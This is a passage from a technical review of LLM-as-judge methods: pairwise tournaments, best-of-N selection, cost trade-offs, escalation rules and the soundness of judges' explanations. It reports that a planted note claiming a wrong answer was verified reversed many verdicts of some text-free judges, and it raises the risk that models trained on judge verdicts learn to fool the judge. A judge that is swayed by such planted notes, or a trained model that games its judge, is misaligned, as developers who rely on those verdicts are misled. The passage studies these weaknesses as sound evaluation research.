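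Chance and wording can also distort a comparison between two prompts. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated these effects by both repeating and rewording the prompts. They found that thinking makes verdicts vary more from call to call. This is compatible with the narrowing that Wang and colleagues measured in the judge's probabilities after a single explanation, because two calls can each end in near certainty and still disagree if their reasoning differs.

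A judge that gives repeatable answers can still be sensitive to the wording of its prompt. With thinking off, two identical calls to Qwen3.6-27B disagreed about 35% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1 and less than 1% of the time at temperature 0. But lowering the temperature also increased the variation due to prompt wording nearly fivefold. Wang and colleagues generated their explanations at the equivalent of temperature 0, with a single prompt for each format, so some of the effect they attribute to explaining may come from the wording of their prompts.

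How ties are scored can matter as much as the prompt. Feng, Meng and colleagues also had Qwen3.6-27B vote on each pair, with equal numbers of calls in both orders. Lowering the temperature produced more tied votes. Breaking those ties with a coin toss, instead of counting them as no decision, changed the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 points, nearly as much as the average gain Jayarao and colleagues found from thinking. Explaining also changes how often a judge's scores tie, so its measured benefit can depend on how ties are scored.

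## Comparing complete answers and picking the best of many

A judge that compares two answers at a time can still choose among 8 or 64 if a system organises the comparisons. The system can run a knockout tournament, as Kawabata and Sugawara did to choose explanations. It can also run a round robin, in which the judge compares every pair and the system returns the answer with the most wins, much as SWAP does with its points. Alternatively, the system can put all the answers in one prompt and ask the judge for the best.

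### Tournament arithmetic

Suppose one of eight answers is right. A judge that gets each comparison right 80% of the time will select it after three knockout rounds 51% of the time (0.8³), compared with 73% for a judge with 90% accuracy. Each doubling of the number of answers adds a round, so with one right answer among 64, the figures fall to 26% and 53%. If two of the original eight answers are right and the pairings are random, one of them wins 74% of the time with the weaker judge and 90% with the stronger one.

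A round robin tolerates more of the judge's errors than a knockout, because the right answer can lose a match and still finish first. Suppose that only one of eight answers is right, the judge chooses at random between two wrong answers, and the system breaks ties at random. The right answer then wins a round robin about 65% of the time if the judge is 80% accurate, and 86% of the time if it is 90% accurate. But a round robin takes 28 comparisons, while a knockout takes 7. Running each knockout match three times and following the majority takes 21 comparisons and picks the right answer more often than the round robin does, 72% of the time with the less accurate judge. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) shows theoretically that a knockout can find a nearly best item with a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items, and that no method can improve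 on this by more than a constant factor.

These figures treat the judge's errors as independent. If the judge tends to repeat its mistakes, repeating a match will help much less.

The table shows how many judge calls each method needs. The number of rounds matters because each round must finish before the next can start.

| Method | Calls for 8 answers | Calls for 64 answers | Rounds for 64 answers |
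| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring each answer alone | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| Knockout of pairs | 7 | 63 | 6 |
| Round robin | 28 | 2,016 | 1 |
| Prompts with up to 16 answers | 1 | 5 | 2 |

In the last row, the judge picks a winner from 16 answers in each of four prompts, then picks from the four winners in a fifth. The knockout and round-robin counts are for a judge that sees each pair in only one order.

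### PairJudge RM

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to judge maths solutions in a knockout tournament. In one example, the problem is to find the perimeter of a regular hexagon made up of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. One solution gives each side as 7 inches and the hexagon's perimeter as 42. The other multiplies 21 by 6 to get 126. The judge checks each solution in writing, then labels the first correct and the second incorrect.

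The system pairs only solutions with different final answers, since comparing two with the same answer would be pointless. If the judge labels only one solution correct, that solution advances. If the judge accepts both, the system picks one at random, and if the judge rejects both, the system eliminates both. The judge's text is only partly contrastive because the judge checks the solutions one after the other, though it can use each to check the other.

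The teacher, Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged 343,000 tournaments among solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, making 2.2 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues kept the 1.3 million in which it had labelled both solutions correctly, then dropped those that didn't follow the required format, which left 432,000. The correctness filter is stricter than SWAP's, because a teacher guessing at random would pass it a quarter of the time instead of half.

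The table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500 for solutions by two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 16, 32 and 64 candidates. The scalar row shows the best of seven scalar reward models in each column. A single solution was right 42.0% of the time for the smaller Llama and 59.2% for the larger.

| Chooser | 8B, 16 | 8B, 32 | 8B, 64 | 70B, 16 | 70B, 32 | 70B, 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
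| Majority vote | 57.0 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 70.2 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Best scalar reward model | 55.5 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| PairJudge RM | 61.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 77.4 |

PairJudge RM's lead over the vote grew with the number of candidates, from 4.0 to 6.8 points for the smaller generator and from 2.0 to 3.8 for the larger. With a third generator, Qwen 2.5 7B, the lead stayed between 2 and 3 points. Averaged over all three, PairJudge RM beat the vote by 3.6 points and the best scalar model by 6.7. On the harder problems of OlympiadBench, it led the vote by an average of 1.1 points and the best scalar model by 3.9, though the vote scored higher than PairJudge RM in two of nine settings.

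The scalar models are a weak control because they had different base models and training data. Liu and colleagues also trained a critic that writes a check of one solution at a time, using the same problems, solutions and training budget as the pairwise judge. The critic labelled 67.7% of MATH solutions and 56.9% of OlympiadBench solutions correctly, compared with 70.4% and 64.2% for the pairwise judge. Since both write before deciding, this is fairly good evidence that comparing helps. Part of the advantage may arise because the two solutions in each test pair had different answers, so at most one could be right, and only the pairwise judge was given both.

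None of the main experiments removes the explanation from PairJudge RM. The closest experiment tests an existing pairwise model that outputs a preference score without reasoning. That model averaged 62.4% on MATH-500, compared with 73.0% for PairJudge RM, but its base model and training were also different.

### GenSelect

Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *GenSelect*, showed a judge up to 16 solutions at once. They prompted the judge to group the solutions by final answer, explain the contradictions between groups, eliminate solutions with clear errors and compare the rest. The judge read a summary of each solution because the full reasoning took up more space without noticeably improving the choice.

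They used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to write and judge 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One solution | 60.0 |
| Majority vote | 68.4 |
| Scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters | 66.8 |
| QwQ checking each solution alone | 69.1 |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1 |
| GenSelect, majority of eight runs | 73.4 |
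| Coverage | 85.2 |

By Hou's measure, eight runs of GenSelect achieved 53% of the possible gain, and the majority vote achieved 33%. The gap between GenSelect and separate checks suggests that comparing helps, since QwQ reasons at length in both cases. However, a judge that sees 16 solutions can also see which answer is most common, and may choose it partly for that reason.

Group size hardly mattered. Comparing 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions at a time gave between 72.1% and 72.6%, so five large comparisons did about as well as 63 small ones.

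Members of Toshniwal's team had earlier shortened the explanations when they trained their own models to select. For the training data, QwQ-32B chose from groups of up to 16 solutions, with at least one right and one wrong solution in each group. The team kept the 565,000 of its million selections that picked a right solution, and a second model condensed QwQ's long reasoning into a short comparison. Models trained to write only the short comparison were just 1–2% less accurate than models trained on the full reasoning. A judge may therefore need much less text than QwQ normally writes. This doesn't show that a judge could do without an explanation, and Toshniwal and colleagues didn't test GenSelect without one.

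Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues later trained a much smaller selector, Qwen3 1.7B, without written comparisons from a teacher (*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing a correct solution from groups of 2 to 16, in which at most half were correct. The table gives percent accuracy for choosing among eight solutions generated by Qwen3 8B.

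| Chooser | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 83.8 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, prompted | 78.8 | 72.9 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on maths selection | 85.8 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Without training, the small model picked answers less accurately than a vote did on all three competitions. After training, it beat the vote, even though the solutions it trained on came from a weaker generator. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the model's lead there is less than one problem.

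### Looking for the point of disagreement

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) tested the idea that comparing answers helps a judge find errors by pointing it to where the answers diverge, as in SWAP's polynomial example.

The system has Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution separately up to 50 times. For every check, the model rewrites the solution as a formal proof and looks for errors. If the three best solutions score within 5% of one another and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs. It identifies where the two solutions diverge and decides which is right at each point. It repeats each comparison 100 times, and the system chooses the solution that wins the most match-ups.

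The table gives the number of problems solved, with and without the comparisons.

| Test | Problems | Majority vote | Separate checks | Checks and comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024, one exam | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, the separate checks did slightly worse than the vote, and the comparisons produced the whole gain. The judge had given the top three solutions an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores alone couldn't separate them. Comparing three pairs adds only 300 calls to the thousands of separate checks, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the improvement. But each figure comes from a single run, and the gains on the last two tests are too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a scalar reward model or comparisons without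 explanations.

Choosing answers by the judge's checks kept getting more accurate with more candidates, long after voting had stopped improving. On AIME, a vote over 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than a vote over 50. On one problem, the right answer, 601, appeared once in 200 solutions, while the wrong answer 1 appeared 124 times. The right solution scored 98% on the checks, and the next best answer scored 76%. On problems with at least one right solution, the judge also became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a right solution that is clearly written and easy to check.

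A second experiment gives less support for comparing solutions. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs, each with a right and a wrong solution, and had five other models either judge one solution at a time or compare the two. If a model judged both solutions separately and broke ties at random, its accuracy at picking the right one would be the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong solutions. The table shows this calculated accuracy next to the measured accuracy for comparing, in percent.

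| Model | Separate judgments | Comparing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 43.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66.0 | 80.0 |
| o1-preview | 84.4 | 84.5 |

Only one of the five models clearly judged better when comparing solutions, although the prompt suggested looking for disagreements. GPT-4o may have scored below 50% by calling both solutions correct, which the instructions allowed. These models are old, and the pairs came from cases that were hard for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the result shows that putting two solutions side by side doesn't guarantee a better judgment.

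### Spending the same computation on more answers

The usual way to test a judge is to give it and the majority vote the same number of solutions, which ignores the cost of judging. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave both methods the same computation instead. They measured the cost of a method as

C = S · (1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V the number of written checks per solution and λ the length of a check relative to a solution. Their trained judge wrote checks twice as long as a solution. With 32 checks per solution, each judged solution costs as much as 65 unjudged ones, so a system could take a vote over 260 solutions for the price of judging four.

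With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, judging needed a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy, but eight times as much computation. Beating the best voting result by 3.8% took 128 times as much computation. The results were similar for a larger model, for science questions and for QwQ-32B, where judging needed four times as much computation to match voting. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so beyond that point judging was the better use of extra computation. Judging helped most on hard problems, where its relative improvement over voting was up to 30%.

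This is a serious objection to the results for PairJudge RM and for Zhao and colleagues' system, which at full size would write about 130 million tokens for one AIME problem. But Singhi and colleagues tested only judges that check one solution at a time, often many times each, and comparing solutions can take far fewer calls.

Toshniwal and colleagues tested comparison more directly. With a fixed number of calls, they either used all of them to generate solutions and took a majority vote, or used half for solutions and half for GenSelect. Each cell gives percent accuracy for the vote, then for GenSelect.

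| Total calls | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.8 / 82.4 | 66.4 / 69.5 |
| 16 | 84.4 / 85.9 | 66.8 / 69.5 |
| 32 | 84.4 / 87.1 | 68.0 / 71.9 |

GenSelect won in five of the six cases, so comparing can be worth the extra compute even at small budgets. However, the experiment measures budgets in calls instead of tokens, and each selection call takes many solutions as input. The leads are also modest, since three points on this test is about eight problems.

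The objection has less force for programming, where a simple vote is of little use, as with essays. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models judge their own programs, either grading one at a time from 1 to 10 or grading two together on the same scale. The pairwise version matches programs with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and gives more weight to wins by a wide margin. With 64 calls, including those used to write the programs, Qwen3 4B averaged about 45% with pairwise grading and 33% with separate grading. Ties were again a problem for separate grading. On one task, the judge gave 12 of 16 programs full marks, although only four were correct.

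The pairwise method also worked on real software repairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 GitHub issues and then judged them without running any code. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the issues, while choosing a patch by separate grading fixed 28.3% and choosing by pairwise grading fixed 33.3%. Singh and colleagues didn't test whether the judge's reasoning contributed to the gain. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) suggests that comparing can help by itself. Its verifier, which processed all the solutions together and output confidence scores, did significantly better than verifiers that scored each solution alone.

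With stronger generators, an ordinary pairwise judge doesn't always beat a vote among the answers. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockout tournaments among eight answers, with a smaller model from the generator's family as the judge. One version asked the judge five times which answer was better. The other asked it five questions about different aspects, such as logical soundness and domain knowledge, and took a vote. The table gives percent accuracy on two maths competitions and on part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields.

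| Generator and chooser | AIME | HMMT | HLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, majority vote | 96.7 | 50.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, scalar reward model | 97.3 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, general comparison | 95.3 | 49.5 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, comparison by aspect | 98.0 | 54.8 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2, majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2, scalar reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 |
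| GPT-5.2, general comparison | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.2, comparison by aspect | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 |

The general comparison lost to the vote in four of the six cases. Asking the general question five times instead of once added at most 3.2 points, which would be expected if a judge tends to repeat its errors. Asking about different aspects worked better, perhaps because each question directs the judge to a different kind of mistake. In matches between a right and a wrong answer, the aspect vote picked the right one 78–92% of the time. At those rates, a single right answer among the eight would have a 48–79% chance of winning the tournament, but most problems had several right answers.

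Guan and Du's design doesn't resolve the equal-computation objection. A knockout among eight answers takes 70 calls to the judge (seven matches, five questions each, with the answers shown in both orders), while the vote they tested it against used only the same eight answers.

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models chose among 128 of their own solutions. Judging several solutions together reduced systematic errors compared with scoring each one alone, but additional rounds of judging didn't close the remaining gap to perfect selection.

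## Cost, and when a direct verdict is enough

A direct verdict takes a judge one token, while an explanation can take thousands, and a tournament multiplies the difference by the number of comparisons. Subramanian measured the resources the extra text uses and the benefit it brings. Fourteen of the judges can't write, so they read a question and its candidates once and return a probability for each possible verdict. One is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe.

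The other judges were ordinary language models instructed to return only a verdict and a probability. Any reasoning therefore took place in their thinking mode, which doesn't necessarily include a comparison of the candidates.

### The price of reasoning

The table shows percent accuracy on JudgeBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On LLMBar, the judge picks which of two answers follows the instructions, and on RewardBench 2 it picks one answer from four. Kev-4B, which judges without writing any text, is built on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B.

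| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6 | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning | 84.0 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| Kev-4B, text-free | 66.6 | 71.8 | 57.3 |
| Jev, text-free | 82.3 | 87.4 | 81.7 |
| d1-ultra, text-free | 84.6 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Reasoning removed more than half of GPT-5.6's errors on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to solve a hard problem. On LLMBar, it raised the model's accuracy by only 1.8 points, or about eight of 419 pairs. The small Qwen model gained 17 points on the same LLMBar pairs, so a weak model may need to reason about a task that a strong model can judge directly.

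With one call per pair, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's cost per 1,000 judgments from $3.29 to $6.76 on JudgeBench and from $1.00 to $1.80 on LLMBar. Each extra correct verdict cost about 4 cents on JudgeBench and 3 cents on LLMBar. Reasoning added fewer correct verdicts on LLMBar, but LLMBar's pairs are also cheaper to judge. These are list prices, and Subramanian had to assume which tier of GPT-5.6 the service had supplied. At Jev's prices, 1,000 text-free verdicts on JudgeBench would cost about 9 cents.

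The difference in time was even larger. On a laptop, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds to reason about a pair, while Kev-4B answered in 0.70 seconds. Subramanian capped the reasoning at 4,000 tokens and forced a verdict if the model ran out, which happened on 63% of JudgeBench pairs. The forced verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the rest, so even unfinished reasoning seems to have helped. However, the reasoning version was given each pair in only one order, and other jobs were running on the laptop during the timings.

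The lack of reasoning doesn't explain every weakness of the text-free models. On inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, Jev scored 70.8%, while GPT-5.6 scored 82.7% with reasoning and 81.3% without it. Some text-free models were also easy to manipulate. A note after the wrong answer claiming that someone had verified it reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49% of another model's. It reversed none of a third model's, and 2% of GPT-5.6's when it ran without reasoning.

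### Verdicts that a judge can read off the text

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared a slightly older version of Jev with GPT-6 at low reasoning effort. The paper distinguishes verdicts a judge can reach by reading the text from those it has to derive. Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, on harmful requests and on whether the supplied evidence supported an answer. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on maths and 28 on logic puzzles.

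The same difference appears among coding tasks. Both judges got 99–100% of one set of code pairs right, because the bugs were visible in the text. On programming problems where the judge had to trace what the code does, Jev trailed by 21 points. This fits the theoretical argument that written steps help most when a judge must carry out a long chain of dependent operations.

Whether GPT-6 is worth paying for also depends on how difficult the items are. Li and colleagues sorted items by how many of 13 other judges had got them wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, Jev scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. On the 311 that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%, and many of those items had questionable labels. The whole gap between the two models came from the remaining items, so paying for GPT-6 on every item would waste most of the money.

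In this study, GPT-6 cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments and Jev cost 4.4 cents. The two models differ in more than reasoning, and some of GPT-6's lead may come from greater knowledge. Their apparent tie on RewardBench also slightly overstates Jev's performance relative to GPT-6. When a team member judged the disputed items in a sample of 400 pairs, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, GPT-6 was three points ahead.

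For some tasks, neither kind of judge was good enough. On general answers with no source to check them against, Jev agreed with human labels of false statements 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 agreed 56.0%, while guessing would give 50%.

### One reference answer for every candidate

A text-free judge can do much better on problems it can't solve if another model solves them first. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 reason about each question once and write a short final answer. The text-free models then estimated, for one candidate at a time, the probability that its final answer agreed with this reference. Kev-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. Eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

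The saving depends on how many candidates share the reference. With two candidates per question, as on JudgeBench, Kev-4B and the references cost $4.47 per 1,000 judgments, a third less than having GPT-5.6 reason about each pair. The saving was much larger when judges chose among 16 answers to each of 180 exam and maths questions. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer and what it cost per question.

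| Method | Correct choices (%) | Cost (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 41.1 | – |
| GPT-5.6 scoring each answer | 74.4 | – |
| GPT-5.6 scoring each answer with reasoning | 91.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 scoring each answer with reasoning | 94.6 | 13.1 |
| Jev with a GPT-5.6 reference | 90.8 | 0.5 |

With references, the 14 text-free models scored between 87.2% and 92.8%. Jev cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, mainly because GPT-5.6 had to reason only once instead of 16 times. A judge that reads all 16 answers in one prompt, as GenSelect does, would also avoid most of that cost, but Subramanian didn't test one. As with majority voting, a fair test would give each method the same amount of computation.

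The reference is itself an answer by a strong model, so a user who only wants an answer could simply use it and ignore the 16 candidates. The method makes more sense when the candidates matter, for example when a developer is grading a weaker model's answers or using them for training.

These results suggest that on questions with one right answer, reasoning helps a judge mainly by supplying the solution. Once Kev-4B had a solution, it could choose well without describing how the candidates differed. Similarly, GPT-4 made the fewest mistakes judging maths answers when it first solved the problem in a separate call. But Kev-4B's reference came from GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, so it also provided knowledge that Kev-4B's own explanation might have lacked. Qwen3.5-4B, doing its own reasoning, scored four points lower on JudgeBench than Kev-4B with a reference, but the difference wasn't significant.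 A cleaner test would have the small model write its own references.

When many different answers are acceptable, giving the judge a reference answer can make it less accurate. On RewardBench 2's requests with precise instructions, Kev-4B picked the best of four answers 45% of the time without a reference and 28% of the time with one, barely above chance. Jev's overall score on that benchmark fell from 81.7% to 75.4% with a reference. For requests with precise instructions, the judge has to check whether each answer does what the user asked, which it can't determine just by matching the answer to a reference.

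### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

Escalation can also save money. A cheap judge gives a direct verdict with a probability, and the system accepts the verdict if the probability is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system sends the pair to a judge that reasons. If a direct verdict costs d, a reasoned one costs r, and the system escalates a share e of the pairs, the average cost per pair is d + e · r.

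Subramanian tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 as the second judge. The first judges included pplx-decider, a text-free model from Perplexity. Accuracy and escalation are percentages, and the last column gives the cost as a percentage of the cost of sending every pair to Opus.

| First judge and test | First judge alone | Escalated | Combined accuracy | Opus alone | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
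| pplx-decider, LLMBar | 90.0 | 17 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 21 |
| Jev, LLMBar | 87.5 | 10 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 15 |
| Kev-4B, LLMBar | 78.2 | 80 | 91.0 | 91.7 | 83 |
| pplx-decider, JudgeBench | 81.5 | 41 | 91.5 | 94.4 | 43 |
| Jev, JudgeBench | 81.5 | 60 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 62 |
| Jev, RewardBench 2 | 82.0 | 0 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 2 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because pplx-decider was already within 1.7 points of Opus, or about five test pairs. On JudgeBench, a harder test, the system escalated about half of the pairs and still scored two to three points below Opus. Starting with a weak judge like Kev-4B saves little, because its confidence predicts its errors less well.

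The last row shows how the threshold can fail. Subramanian chose each threshold on 30% of the questions and applied it to the rest. On RewardBench 2, Jev's results on that 30% suggested that escalation was unnecessary, so the system never escalated and finished 8.5 points below Opus.

Li and colleagues use a more cautious rule. They run both judges on about 100 labelled pairs and, for each threshold, give each pair a value d of 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. A threshold is acceptable if

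mean(d) − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of d and n the number of pairs. The second term allows for bad luck in a small sample. In one case, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points on 100 pairs, which a simple two-point limit would allow. The formula gave −4.3 points, so the rule moved the threshold to 0.95.

They then ran the system live on 570 new pairs from difficult tests, with GPT-6 as the second judge. Jev alone scored 76.1%, while the combined system matched GPT-6 at 90.2%. But it escalated 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. On easier RewardBench pairs, with a threshold chosen by the simpler rule, the system escalated 25% and scored 93.7%, compared with GPT-6's 92.4%, at 27% of the cost. It could beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes.

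Escalation can't correct an error the first judge makes with confidence. Among pairs where Jev's confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, and on 7 of 136 when the two answers had the same style.

### One model with two modes

In these systems, escalating a pair also means switching to a stronger model, so the gain doesn't come from reasoning alone. The judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* uses one model for both stages, either Qwen3 4B or 8B. The team first trained it on 20,000 labelled pairs to answer "A" or "B" with its first token. The loss was

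−log σ( P(right) − P(wrong) ) − λ · log( P(A) + P(B) ),

where σ is the logistic function. The first term favours the right letter, and the second, with weight λ, discourages any other first token.

In the second stage, the team added the word "tie" after the prompt, which switches the model to written reasoning. In this mode, the model is instructed to compare the two answers step by step, so the text is closer to a contrastive explanation than ordinary thinking is. The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the format.

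Whether the model reasons depends on two measures of its confidence. One is the gap between P(A) and P(B). The other is the average of −log P over the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B, which falls when the model gives those tokens more probability. Each measure's threshold is its average over the training pairs that the model judged correctly. Under the stated rule, the model reasons only if both measures are below their thresholds. But using either measure alone saved more tokens than using both, which suggests that in practice the model reasoned when either one was low.

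The table gives the 8B model's accuracy in percent and the share of tokens it saved compared with always reasoning.

| Benchmark | Direct | Always reasoning | Reasoning when unsure | Tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39 |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22 |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6 |

The average saving was 22.5% in tokens and 27% in time, with almost no loss of accuracy. There was almost no saving on JudgeBench, where the model was rarely confident. A simpler rule that used only the gap between A and B saved 29% there and scored slightly higher, at 73.4%, but it lost a point on RM-Bench.

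Reasoning also introduced many errors. Across 700 JudgeBench verdicts (350 pairs in both orders), it corrected 180 and made 127 wrong. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the 4B model scored 58.0% with reasoning and 63.6% with direct verdicts. Always picking the better mode would give the 8B model 90.3% on JudgeBench, so a better trigger could improve accuracy as well as save compute. The team tested only these two small models, and the reasoning mode had its own extra stage of training, so the gap between the modes isn't due only to writing a comparison.

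In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a similar judge from Qwen3 14B. It first gives a verdict. If it assigns that verdict a probability below 99.3%, it writes a comparison of the answers and decides again. Averaged over the same three benchmarks, it scored 76.8% with direct verdicts, 82.9% when it always reconsidered and 81.1% when it reconsidered only below that threshold. In training, Zhu and colleagues showed the model every pair twice, once with each possible first verdict already filled in, to give it practice in reversing the first verdict.

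A simpler version of the judge, trained only to imitate correct verdicts, gained just 0.4 points on average from reconsidering. Another, trained with reinforcement learning but without the filled-in verdicts, gained 3.5 points, though the effect depended heavily on the test. Reconsidering raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 62.9% to 74.2% but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.2% to 90.0%.

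## The soundness of explanations and their effect when judges train other models

Selection accuracy measures how often a judge picks the right output, without assessing the comparison it writes first. That is enough for someone who only wants the best of 16 answers. People who read the explanations to check on a judge, and developers who use its verdicts to train other models, also need to know whether the reasons are right, whether those reasons determine the verdict, and whether a model trained on the verdicts can learn to fool the judge.

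### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can choose correctly and explain badly, which is why flawed explanations pass filters that check only the choice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how far judges' reasons match those of experts. (This is not the team that studied sharpening.) They used HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs in which experts chose the better answer and explained why. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points and dropped vague ones, and the team kept pairs with three to seven points. The judge lists its five main reasons before its verdict, and another language model matches them to the expert's points, giving each match a score from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a broad remark can't earn credit for several. The measure, called rationale consistency, is

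RC = average over all pairs of S / H,

where H is the number of expert points and S is the highest total score that any such matching allows.

In one pair, a user wants short ads for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit and a mention of playing in advance. The expert preferred answer B because answer A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, but noted that B leaves out playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B. o3 found three of the expert's four points and scored 75%. o3-mini scored 0%. It praised B's emoji and its heading, which describes the ads as under 100 characters, but never checked the length of either answer.

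Of the 19 models tested, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was similarly close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but lower in consistency. The best models scored only about 40% on consistency, but this can understate how many of their reasons were sound. Five reasons can cover at most 71% of an expert's seven points, and a sound reason that the expert didn't mention doesn't count. The measure is therefore more useful for ranking judges than for estimating the share of their reasons that are sound. Using a stronger model to match the judges' reasons to the experts' gave nearly identical scores, and the ranking was similar on creative writing with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

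Wang and colleagues then used the expert points in reinforcement learning. A wrong verdict earned nothing. A right verdict earned

(1/H) · Σ P(k),

where the sum runs over the positions k of the judge's matched reasons, and P(k) is the share of its first k reasons that match. With four expert points, a judge whose first, second and fourth reasons match earns (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 4, or 0.69. If its third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it earns 0.36, so the reward favours putting the important reasons first. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them.

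The table compares this reward with one for right verdicts only, in percent accuracy.

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B, verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The gains on JudgeBench are large, at about 32 and 22 of its 350 pairs. However, the judges trained on both signals also had richer data, because an expert's list of reasons contains much more information than a label. The result shows that experts' reasons are valuable for training, but not that each better choice came from a better explanation.

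Rewarding judges only for their verdicts made their reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1%, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37.2%. On creative writing, which wasn't the source of the training reasons, consistency fell from 23.9% to 16.8% with the verdict-only reward and rose slightly, to 25.3%, with the combined reward. Judges trained either way earned nearly the same reward for correct verdicts throughout training, so a developer who tracked only that reward would have missed the difference in their reasons.

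The verdict-only judge also compared the answers less often. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without mentioning the other rose from 18% to 62%. With both rewards, that share fell to 0.05%. Guo and colleagues' word searches had given slight evidence of the opposite, but their judges had a different base model and training data.

### Scoring reasons without an expert

Few datasets include experts' reasons. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, had language models grade each explanation on three qualities instead:

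- Soundness: whether each claim fits the evidence it cites and follows from earlier claims. A conclusion gets no higher a score than the weakest claim it depends on.
- Coverage: how many of the important differences the explanation deals with. A separate model lists up to six of these without seeing the explanation.
- Decision support: whether the verified points justify the verdict even if everything left unsaid favours the other answer.

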